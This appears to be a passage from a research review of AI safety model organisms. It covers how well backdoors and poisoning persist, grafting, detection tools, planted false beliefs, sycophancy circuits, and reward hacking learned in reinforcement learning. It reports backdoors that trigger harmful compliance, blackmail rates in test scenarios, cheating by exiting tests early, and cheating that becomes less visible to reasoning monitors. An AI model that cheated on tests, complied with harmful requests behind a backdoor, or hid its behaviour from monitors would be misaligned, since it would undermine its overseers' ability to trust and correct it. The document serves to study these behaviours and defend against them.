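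Backdoors in open models have often been less durable. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned three Qwen coding models to issue a malicious command when code contained a particular comment. They then trained the models on clean software tasks and tested them on 100 prompts, with one answer per prompt.

| Model | After planting | After clean supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
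|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

A one-point change on 100 prompts is too small to be meaningful. Reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor roughly unchanged, which agrees with the results for poisoned pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the success rate of the backdoor planted in pretraining from 30 to 92 percent in one study, and lowered that of the backdoor planted by fine-tuning from 100 to 20 percent in another. These results are hard to compare directly because the first rate started low, as the model didn't know the format before fine-tuning, and because the studies differ in trigger, training text and scoring.

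Zhan and colleagues used demonstrations, a fixed artificial trigger and single answers. The pretrained models closest to that setup, which were trained on demonstrations with the rare trigger, had a final success rate of 0.0 percent per answer at every size. Even the models trained on descriptions reached only 1.8 percent with that trigger. On this comparison, the backdoors planted by fine-tuning lasted better. This isn't a fair test either, because the fine-tuned backdoors started at full strength and went through 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning, while the pretrained models went through more than 10,000.

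None of these studies ran a fair comparison, which would use the same documents to plant the same behavior during pretraining in one model and after pretraining in another, then give both models the same post-training.

### Whether early planting is harder to detect

Szablewski and colleagues expect a quirk to be harder to detect the earlier it enters training, because its signal becomes more diffuse and entangled with everything else the model learns. Consistent with this, their integrated DPO models were among those whose quirks were hardest to detect. But their expectation is an extrapolation, because they changed only one stage of post-training and never planted a quirk during pretraining.

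Many detection tools need a clean reference model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* assumes that the auditor has the checkpoint from before the backdoor, plus about five clean models fine-tuned from it. A model poisoned throughout pretraining has no clean checkpoint. An auditor could train a clean model from scratch, but if it started from different random weights, its internal directions wouldn't line up with those of the suspect model, so subtracting activations or weights would reveal little. Comparing output probabilities would still work if the two models shared a vocabulary.

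A test from November 2026 seems to point the other way. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read the files but not run code. The poison made the model write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra identified a model poisoned during pretraining in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by further training after pretraining in 7 of 10.

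Someone guessing at random would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six. The gap between the two results is also small. If both tasks were equally hard, all three misses in the 20 runs would fall on the same task about one time in five. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, showed a clearer gap. It was right in 23 of 28 completed runs on the first task and 8 of 21 on the second. But all of these runs examined the same few models, so they show how consistently an AI reads those particular weights, not how often it would succeed on new models.

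The two tasks also differed in how similar the poisoned model was to the clean one. Goworek and colleagues trained the model poisoned during pretraining separately from the clean model, so their weights differed throughout. The other poisoned model was the clean model plus a little extra training, so Astra had to choose between two nearly identical sets of weights. A fairer comparison would use clean models whose training histories differed from those of the poisoned models by the same amount in both tasks.

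Astra's evidence in the first task depended on which behavior had been planted. It noticed that the poisoned model had learned vectors for a few special tokens that almost never occur in normal text, while in the clean model those vectors looked untrained. The difference probably arose because the gibberish in the poison was drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens, whereas documents about Italian food would leave no such trace. Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger, and it did not find the real trigger or work out what the poisoned model did in any run. In the second task, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

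Inspecting a model's weights can reveal a planted behavior without a clean model for comparison if the planting left unusual structures. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), an AI agent flagged every image-and-text model with a backdoor written directly into its weights, and no clean ones. The agent found signals running through normally inactive channels, and weights aligned with the words the backdoor was meant to produce. Such edits are deliberate and local, so there is little reason to expect the same patterns from a behavior that the model learned gradually, along with the rest of its knowledge.

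No one has yet tested whether planting a behavior during pretraining hides it from auditing tools. Hu and colleagues' models would be a good place to start, because each size has a clean counterpart that went through the same pipeline. An investigator could compare the poisoned and clean models' output probabilities on ordinary text, or try assisted text completion on the poisoned model alone.

### Fine-tuning as a stand-in

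Because pretraining is expensive, some researchers fine-tune a finished model and treat the result as a proxy for one poisoned during pretraining. In *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They call direct study at pretraining scale effectively infeasible and argue that fine-tuning gives precise control while largely preserving the model's existing representations.

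The backdoor was weak. The trigger turned a refusal into compliance for 12 to 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model, but turned compliance into a refusal for 15 to 27 percent. In three of the six models, it caused refusals more often than it removed them. Kumar and colleagues analyze how predictions change from layer to layer when the trigger is present, but the behavior is so inconsistent that it is hard to know what those measurements show, even about fine-tuned backdoors.

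A proxy of this kind can show whether a tool responds to a trigger at all, but not the effects of extreme dilution or later training, because it involves neither. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, add that fine-tuned backdoors made with little compute often damage a model so visibly that nobody would deploy it. Their backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test shifted by −7.5 to +10 points, and many strings besides the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. Finding the actual trigger was much harder, and their best method recovered it 42 percent of the time.

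Pretraining small models is more practical than the need for a proxy suggests. Hu and colleagues pretrained their smallest model in 2.2 days on 8 GPUs and their largest in 4.5 days on 16.

### Grafting a belief onto a later checkpoint

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a closer substitute called grafting. They train the raw model on synthetic documents, record the weight change Δ, and add it to the finished model:

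θ_grafted = θ_finished + Δ = θ_raw + Δ + (θ_finished − θ_raw).

In the second form, the result is the raw model plus the effect of the documents plus the effect of post-training, as if the two changes didn't influence each other.

The main benefit of grafting is less damage to the model's other beliefs. After Nutter and colleagues planted AuditBench quirks in Qwen3-14B by fine-tuning the finished model, it gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being a real person, compared with 25 percent for the grafted version and 1 percent for the unaltered model. The grafted quirks were sometimes weaker, which could explain part of the difference. But in a separate test with false facts, the researchers stopped the ordinary fine-tuning when the model believed those facts about as strongly as the grafted model did, and the grafted model was still better at telling real things from invented ones.

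To compare grafting with planting a quirk before post-training, they trained an animal-welfare quirk into the Qwen3-14B base model during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then post-trained the model on 200,000 examples. The control went through the same stages without the quirk. The scores below range from 0 to 100.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Strength of the quirk | School mathematics | Consistency of preferences |
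|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 82 | 18 |
| Mid-trained, then post-trained | 46 | 92 | 16 |
| Grafted | 72 | 65 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned after post-training | 66 | 3 | 11 |

Grafting came closer to mid-training than ordinary fine-tuning did on mathematics and preferences, but it made the quirk much stronger than mid-training did. It also caused about two-thirds as much false belief in invented entities as fine-tuning the finished model, while real mid-training caused hardly any.

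The larger limitation is that a graft never goes through post-training. Nutter and colleagues tested versions of Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, that other researchers had mid-trained on equal amounts of ordinary text and documents about good values. According to those researchers, before post-training the mid-trained model never blackmailed anyone in a test scenario, while the control did so in 19 percent of cases. Post-training undid most of this benefit. After supervised fine-tuning, the mid-trained model blackmailed in 31.5 percent of cases and the control in 37 percent, and after reinforcement learning the rates were 32.5 and 45 percent. The grafted versions blackmailed in only 1.2 and 0.2 percent of cases, because Nutter and colleagues added the change after the post-training that would have weakened it.

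Grafting can therefore suggest what a set of documents would teach a model, but not how much of it would survive later training. In the Nemotron result, half of the mid-training data wasn't enough to keep a general tendency in place, which fits the possibility that general tendencies fade more easily than triggered ones.

How well grafting works also depends on the type of training data. When Nutter and colleagues grafted a weight change learned from conversations containing bad medical advice, the model gave broadly misaligned answers only 0.13 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. They had to triple the weight change to get a rate similar to that of fine-tuning.

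For research on detection, a grafted model has the same weakness as a fine-tuned one. An auditor who subtracts the finished model's weights from the grafted model's recovers Δ exactly, with none of the later training mixed in. This would make the behavior much easier to find with a tool that reads weight differences than if it had been in the model since pretraining.

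## Comparisons with behaviors and knowledge that nobody planted

Auditors want to find the habits that models pick up in training without anyone planting them. To learn whether any method of planting a behavior produces something similar, researchers need to compare planted behavior with behavior or knowledge that nobody planted. Comparing the methods with one another can only show which one leaves the most readable trace.

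### What "realistic" could mean

A model organism can be realistic in its training history, in how it behaves apart from the quirk, or in how the quirk works inside it. *your model organisms might be fried* covers the first two. A training history is realistic if the quirk could appear and persist in a pipeline that a developer might use. The Arcadia team considers this hard to quantify because developers publish little about their pipelines. A researcher can still compare the training stage, the share of data devoted to the quirk, who wrote the text, and what training came afterwards, all of which have mattered in experiments. By that standard, integrated DPO is more realistic than a separate run on a few thousand quirk examples.

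It is easier to check whether the organism is otherwise normal. The researcher gives it and the model it came from the same tests, which don't involve the quirk, and looks for differences.

Internal similarity is the hardest to establish. A researcher can train a probe on natural cases and test it on planted ones, try to train a probe to distinguish the two, or check whether the same attention heads carry both. All three tests require a natural case for which the researcher knows the answer.

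In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute make the working assumption that a model organism trained in roughly the same way as the model it stands for will have roughly the same internal representations. If so, researchers could check the training instead of the internals. They don't test this assumption.

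### Planted facts and real knowledge

Models learn many true facts in pretraining, so there are plenty of natural cases to compare with planted facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues used this comparison to measure "belief depth", meaning how closely a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible they were to begin with.

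| Group | Number of facts | Example of a planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False events before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| False events after the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

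The three methods compared were prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document fine-tuning. For prompting, which changes no weights, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the one that worked best was kept. For AlphaEdit, the account of each fact was broken into single-sentence claims, which were then edited into the model.

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the fact but don't ask about it directly. A model that has learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false version of the fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear replies.

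Models given the planted facts in a prompt or through document training used them in most of these tasks, although they used blatantly false ones much less. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios, a phenomenon supposedly discovered by a Dr. Elena Marconi. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the document-trained model built its plan on Marconi's research, while the AlphaEdit model listed Fibonacci levels as an ordinary charting tool and did not mention the discovery. Although the training documents were all in English, the document-trained models agreed with the planted facts equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

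AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, and more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. Much of the problem is probably that each edit states a single claim, while these facts are stories with several connected parts. When Slocum and colleagues added enough context to make a claim clear, the edit tended to attach to the context instead of the subject. The result is therefore weak evidence about how AlphaEdit performs on the simple facts it was designed to change.

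Beliefs planted by document training withstood challenges better than beliefs planted by prompting. When document-trained models were told that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, their agreement with the planted fact fell only slightly, while the same instruction substantially weakened prompted beliefs. In a four-turn argument about an invented result of the 2022 Kansas abortion vote, a prompted model eventually called its own account "problematic". Document-trained models often argued back with details from their training documents.

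Extra reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of them consistently reduced belief in the facts, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. This may only mean that reasoning training doesn't teach models to re-examine claims they already treat as true.

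The blatantly false facts were brittle. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it. The probability that the unaltered model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question predicted much of the variation in success between facts, with r² near 0.6 on most measures.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether document-trained models were only pretending to believe a false fact by comparing them with an unaltered model instructed to pretend the fact was true. The unaltered model did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning, while the document-trained models still did well.

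Two sets of training text can repeat the same claim equally often and still leave one model believing it and the other not. Researchers put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the blatantly false facts and had little or no effect on belief in the others. Belief failed to form only when the researchers trained on conversations with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model went back to the truth.

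A rank-1 weight change can be enough to produce a deep belief. One pass through the 40,000 documents worked much worse with a rank-1 adapter than with the usual rank-64 adapter, but ten passes with the rank-1 adapter produced strong belief.

### An ordinary probe and an adversarial one

A model could defend a claim in conversation and still process it differently from what it learned in pretraining. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues used linear probes of the form

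p(true) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation at the last token of a statement, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are what the probe learns. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far a statement lies along it.

They trained the ordinary probe at layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 true and false statements about which category a named thing belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. None of these statements involved a planted fact. They then applied the probe to pairs of answers about the planted facts, and counted a planted fact as a success if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

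Facts planted with documents passed this test in most cases, apart from the most blatant falsehoods. Prompted facts did too, even though the model abandoned them when challenged, which is a reason to be careful with the test. The ordinary probe may detect what the model is treating as correct at the moment, whatever the source. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to reason from first principles, scores fell further for prompted facts than for facts planted with documents.

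The adversarial probe is a stricter test. The ordinary probe isn't trained on planted facts, so it can miss a difference that its training didn't cover. The adversarial probe is trained on planted facts labeled with their real truth values, and it succeeds if any single direction separates planted falsehoods from truths. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they hadn't trained the model on. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing the answer.

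The true planted facts are an important control. Because half of the planted claims are true, a probe can't identify the false ones by detecting that they came from synthetic documents.

The adversarial probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they failed on all the events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five false events before it. These events were "linearly indiscriminable" from real knowledge, meaning that training the probes produced no direction that reliably picked them out.

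Plausibility probably matters because a probe can use only what the model contains. A model that has learned the inverse cube law still contains a great deal of physics that conflicts with it, and that conflict can show up in its activations. A false account of events in 2025 conflicts with nothing in the model, because the training data ended before they happened. A probe therefore has hardly anything to find, and the false account passes the test almost automatically. The result for events before the cutoff is more impressive, because document training made three of the false claims look like knowledge even though the pretraining data contradicted them, perhaps in only a few places.

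A model may believe a planted fact even when a probe can separate that fact from real knowledge. The probe's direction may reflect the style of the documents or the order of training. Slocum and colleagues compared an adversarial probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what the probe relied on. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected for a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to words for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents often present their claims as surprising, so a probe could identify those claims by how abnormal they seem. An auditor using such a probe would learn how the documents were written, but not whether the model believes them.

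When trained without the true planted facts, the probe detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, though it still often classified two of the five as true. Planting a fact with documents therefore leaves a sign of where it came from. An auditor could use this sign, and a capable model with information about the technique might also use it to check whether some of its own knowledge was planted.

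Passing the adversarial test does not prove that a planted fact works exactly like a natural one, because the test used linear probes on a single layer of a fairly small model. The test is also about facts, and a habit such as recommending Italian food has no true or false version to compare.

### Organisms that behave strangely in other ways

The Arcadia team spent two or three weeks on exploratory work to see whether organisms are normal apart from their quirks. They tested AuditBench models, models trained to play characters such as a poet or a mathematician, and models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data. They compared each with the model it came from on general knowledge, instruction following, needless refusals, prediction of web text, and coherence of preferences. The coherence score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how decisively and consistently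 a model chooses between outcomes.

Almost every organism had less coherent preferences than the model it was made from. Many were also considerably worse at following instructions, even when they kept most of their general knowledge, so a knowledge test alone would not have revealed the damage. In one AuditBench model based on Qwen3-14B, the share of replies with properly formed reasoning fell from 100 to 56 percent.

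These tests compare a model organism with the model it was made from, which controls for the original model's abilities but doesn't separate the effects of the quirk from those of the procedure that planted it. Training the original model in the same way on data without the quirk would separate them. Nutter and colleagues had something close to this control in their animal-welfare models, whose preferences were less consistent when the quirk was added at the end of training than when it was added before post-training, so the procedure seems to matter.

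Several people who replied to the note dispute how much is wrong. One of AuditBench's creators said they trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template that had no reasoning tags, because it is harder to train a reasoning model to keep a secret. The template probably accounts for the malformed reasoning. The creators made little use of the Qwen models and took their main results from the Llama versions. Another person added that training a reasoning model on answers alone can damage its reasoning badly. This person had tried full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B and found nothing that prevented the damage.

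A more general objection is that some of the measures don't indicate harm. Perplexity on web text rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary web pages, but an assistant doesn't have to predict them, so a rise isn't clearly bad. The original models were also assistants, so ordinary chat training can't explain the rise, but this doesn't show that the rise is damage. The same reply argued that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well, and that the losses in general knowledge were small. It accepted that the preference measure might reflect something real.

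None of this explains the leakage of training text, which appeared in 15.2 percent of completions from the document-trained Qwen organisms. One model, given only the words "Imagine a world", wrote about opaque answers from PRISM-4, the fictional AI system in its training documents. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of praising people. The document-trained Llama organisms probably leak too, at least outside the chat format, which would explain why assisted text completion worked so well on them.

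A group of independent researchers replied that they had found similar leakage in many other public organisms, including backdoored ones. They let the organism continue a large number of openings and rank the results by

gap(y) = log perplexity of y under a trusted reference model − log perplexity of y under the organism.

A large gap means that a text is much more probable under the organism than under the reference. Completions that revealed the planted behavior often ranked in the top 10 or top 100, and some were word-for-word training samples. On AuditBench, an auditor given the top-ranked completions identified the behavior 73 percent of the time on average, and almost always when the behavior had come from documents. The group warned that a future deceptive model wouldn't leak in this way, so a tool that depends on leakage could perform much better in tests than in use.

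### What ordinary chat training leaves behind

Turning a raw model into an assistant takes far more data than narrow finetuning, but it doesn't always leave a clear trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues applied the Activation Difference Lens to the raw and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found no clear trace in either Llama model. In Qwen3, the only sign was a set of seven Chinese phrases at a single token position, such as "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of". It is unclear whether these phrases are related to chat.

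The comparison holds the tool and the type of model constant and changes the breadth of the training, but the subject changes too, which may matter a good deal. Cake training has a distinctive vocabulary, while training to be a helpful assistant has almost none, so a tool that lists words is likely to miss the assistant training. Steering has a similar problem. Minder and colleagues measured whether steering made answers more like chat data, but a chat model's answers to chat prompts already resemble chat data, which leaves little room for an increase. They also lacked the real training data and used another developer's chat dataset instead. A fairer test would use a broad training set with a recognizable subject somewhere in it.

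Most of the organisms used low-rank adapters, whereas developers usually train all the weights. The adapters aren't what makes planted facts so readable, though, because the trace was slightly stronger when Minder and colleagues planted three false facts with full fine-tuning.

### A bias that was there before post-training

A trace of fine-tuning can only show what fine-tuning added, and some unwanted behavior may already exist in the raw model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one such behavior through several stages of training. When a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and B is wrong, a model that would have answered correctly may switch to B. They call this caving. Other hints have the same effect, such as a fake earlier answer attributed to the model or an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.

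They located the heads behind this with activation patching, replacing each head's output with its output on the same question without the hint. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching the eight most influential heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches they tested, across four types of hint. Patching eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was spread over more heads.

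To test whether post-training had built this mechanism, they copied weights from the raw model into the same heads of the finished assistant. These weights help determine which tokens a head attends to and what it writes to the residual stream. Caving hardly changed, so the difference between the two models isn't in those weights. Raw models also cave often when they read the questions as plain text. They rarely cave in the chat format, but only because most of them rarely answer correctly there and so have few correct answers to abandon. A researcher who tested both models only in the chat format could wrongly conclude that post-training had created the tendency to cave.

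Very little training was enough to bring it out in the chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations with no hints in them, the raw Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 coding examples had about the same effect. A researcher who trained a raw model on a few hundred flattering conversations and then saw it give in to users might therefore conclude that the flattery was the cause, when the chat format alone would have produced the behavior. Training a second copy on neutral conversations would show how much the flattery added. Most model organisms start from finished assistants, where this mistake is less likely.

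The last stage of post-training then made the bias stronger. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 from just after DPO with those from after the final reinforcement learning. The effect of a hint grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. To see where the change had happened, they made each checkpoint use the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, and measured

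M = (effect after the swap − own effect) / (other checkpoint's effect − own effect).

M is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it makes one checkpoint respond to hints just as the other does. For suggested answers, swapping the middle layers gave an M between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Swapping random layers gave an M below 0.3, but only after the researchers excluded a layer containing an important head. In Tulu, random sets that included that layer had scored about as high as the middle layers, so the evidence for the middle layers' role is weaker in that model.

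This design controls for a lot because the checkpoints come from the same training run, answer the same questions, and differ by one stage. It also suggests a problem for model diffing. If the reference model already has most of a bias, subtracting that model removes most of the evidence. Diffing works so well on model organisms partly because the reference model never had the quirk.

It would be useful to know whether planted sycophancy uses the same heads as natural sycophancy. A researcher could train OLMo 2 to agree with users, patch the heads that carry the natural bias, and see whether the planted sycophancy disappears. But the natural circuit plays only a modest part when models answer in their own words, so a planted habit of flattering people in conversation might use other heads and still be realistic.

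### Behaviors that nobody demonstrated

Other behaviors arise in post-training without anyone deliberately putting them into the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, encouraged sycophantic answers and made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

The same work plants traits such as overconfidence, formality and cheerfulness in Llama 3.1 8B by altering the data for 5 percent of the prompts in Dolci's supervised and preference sets. This would be a good basis for comparing planted traits with accidental ones, because both could come from the same datasets, objectives and training stages. But the planted trait is explicit in a small share of the examples, while an accidental one probably comes from a slight tendency spread over many.

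In reinforcement learning, a model can learn a behavior without any example of it. Golechha and colleagues gave models programming problems with faulty tests, which a program could pass without solving the problem, such as by exiting with a success code before the tests ran. The reward depended on passing, so models could get it by cheating or by solving the problem. In one setup, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings.

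In the other setting, the models learned about the tricks from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention them. Before reinforcement learning, the document-trained models named specific tricks in 25 to 30 percent of answers about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models, but they rarely used one without encouragement. After reinforcement learning, both OLMo models used the tricks habitually, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did. The cheating is partly artificial, because the researchers built the faulty tests and made sure the models knew about them. But no training text showed a model cheating on these problems, and the models themselves produced the replies that earned the reward.

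They also ran the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from that of the training in general. One OLMo model that had learned to cheat gave misaligned answers an average of 12.8 percent of the time across several tests, but its control had also drifted towards misalignment, which makes the increase less certain. Results also varied widely between tests. That model gave misaligned answers 65 percent of the time in a scenario about framing a colleague, but no more than 5.5 percent of the time in any other test.

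Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty has no obvious connection to cheating, but it seemed to affect how visible cheating was in OLMo models. Models trained with the penalty cheated about as often as those trained without it, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem and less often mentioned the trick. Golechha and colleagues saw this in only a few runs and don't claim to have established it. If it holds up, two models that learned the same habit from the same reward could differ greatly in how easily a monitor that reads their reasoning would catch them.

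The researchers list several ways their pipeline is unrealistic. They didn't dilute the documents with ordinary text, they added them after mid-training instead of during it, and they skipped DPO and character training. These models could still be used to test the assumption that similar training produces similar internals. The researchers also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on examples of insecure code, which raised its average misalignment by about 4 points. This version learned bad conduct from demonstrations, while the cheating version of the same model learned it from reward. Comparing which directions and heads the two rely on would show how much a model's internals depend on the way it learned this kind of behavior.

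### When an unnatural organism is good enough

A model organism can be useful even if its behavior would not arise naturally. *your model organisms might be fried* discusses two purposes that Hubinger and colleagues gave for building organisms: testing countermeasures and understanding how a behavior works. It accepts that a severe organism may be better for testing countermeasures, because a safety method that removes an extreme and stubborn version of a behavior will probably remove a milder one. *Sleeper Agents* is similarly useful because it shows that standard safety training can fail, whether or not its backdoor would arise by accident.

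This argument doesn't apply to detection, because a severe behavior is hard to remove but easy to notice. A tool's success at finding one therefore overestimates how well it would do on a real model. A demanding test of detection needs a weak quirk in an otherwise normal model, and many organisms are close to the opposite. Severe organisms are still useful for ruling out weak tools, as are the simple rules in *Pando*.

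Planting behaviors also has practical advantages. Golechha and colleagues tried larger models, harder problems and different prompts, but couldn't get consistent misalignment from reward hacking. If a tool finds no misalignment in such a model, the model may not have any. A planted quirk avoids that doubt and costs much less than a reinforcement-learning run.

Naturalness matters more when the goal is to understand how a behavior works. If models normally give in to users through attention heads that formed in pretraining, researchers would learn little about ordinary sycophancy by studying a version that fine-tuning built elsewhere in the model. The Arcadia team suggests using training pipelines like those of real developers and changing a model's motivations instead of forcing the behavior directly. The team also warns against tuning model organisms until they score well on its five measures,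 since a model could pass all five and still be unnatural in ways they don't capture.

Unplanted behaviors that researchers have already traced could serve as test cases. The caving bias has much of what an auditing game needs: a measured strength, a set of heads that carry it, and public checkpoints from before and after the stage that strengthened it. An investigator could be given the two OLMo 2 checkpoints, with no hint about what to look for, and have to discover that the later one caves more easily.
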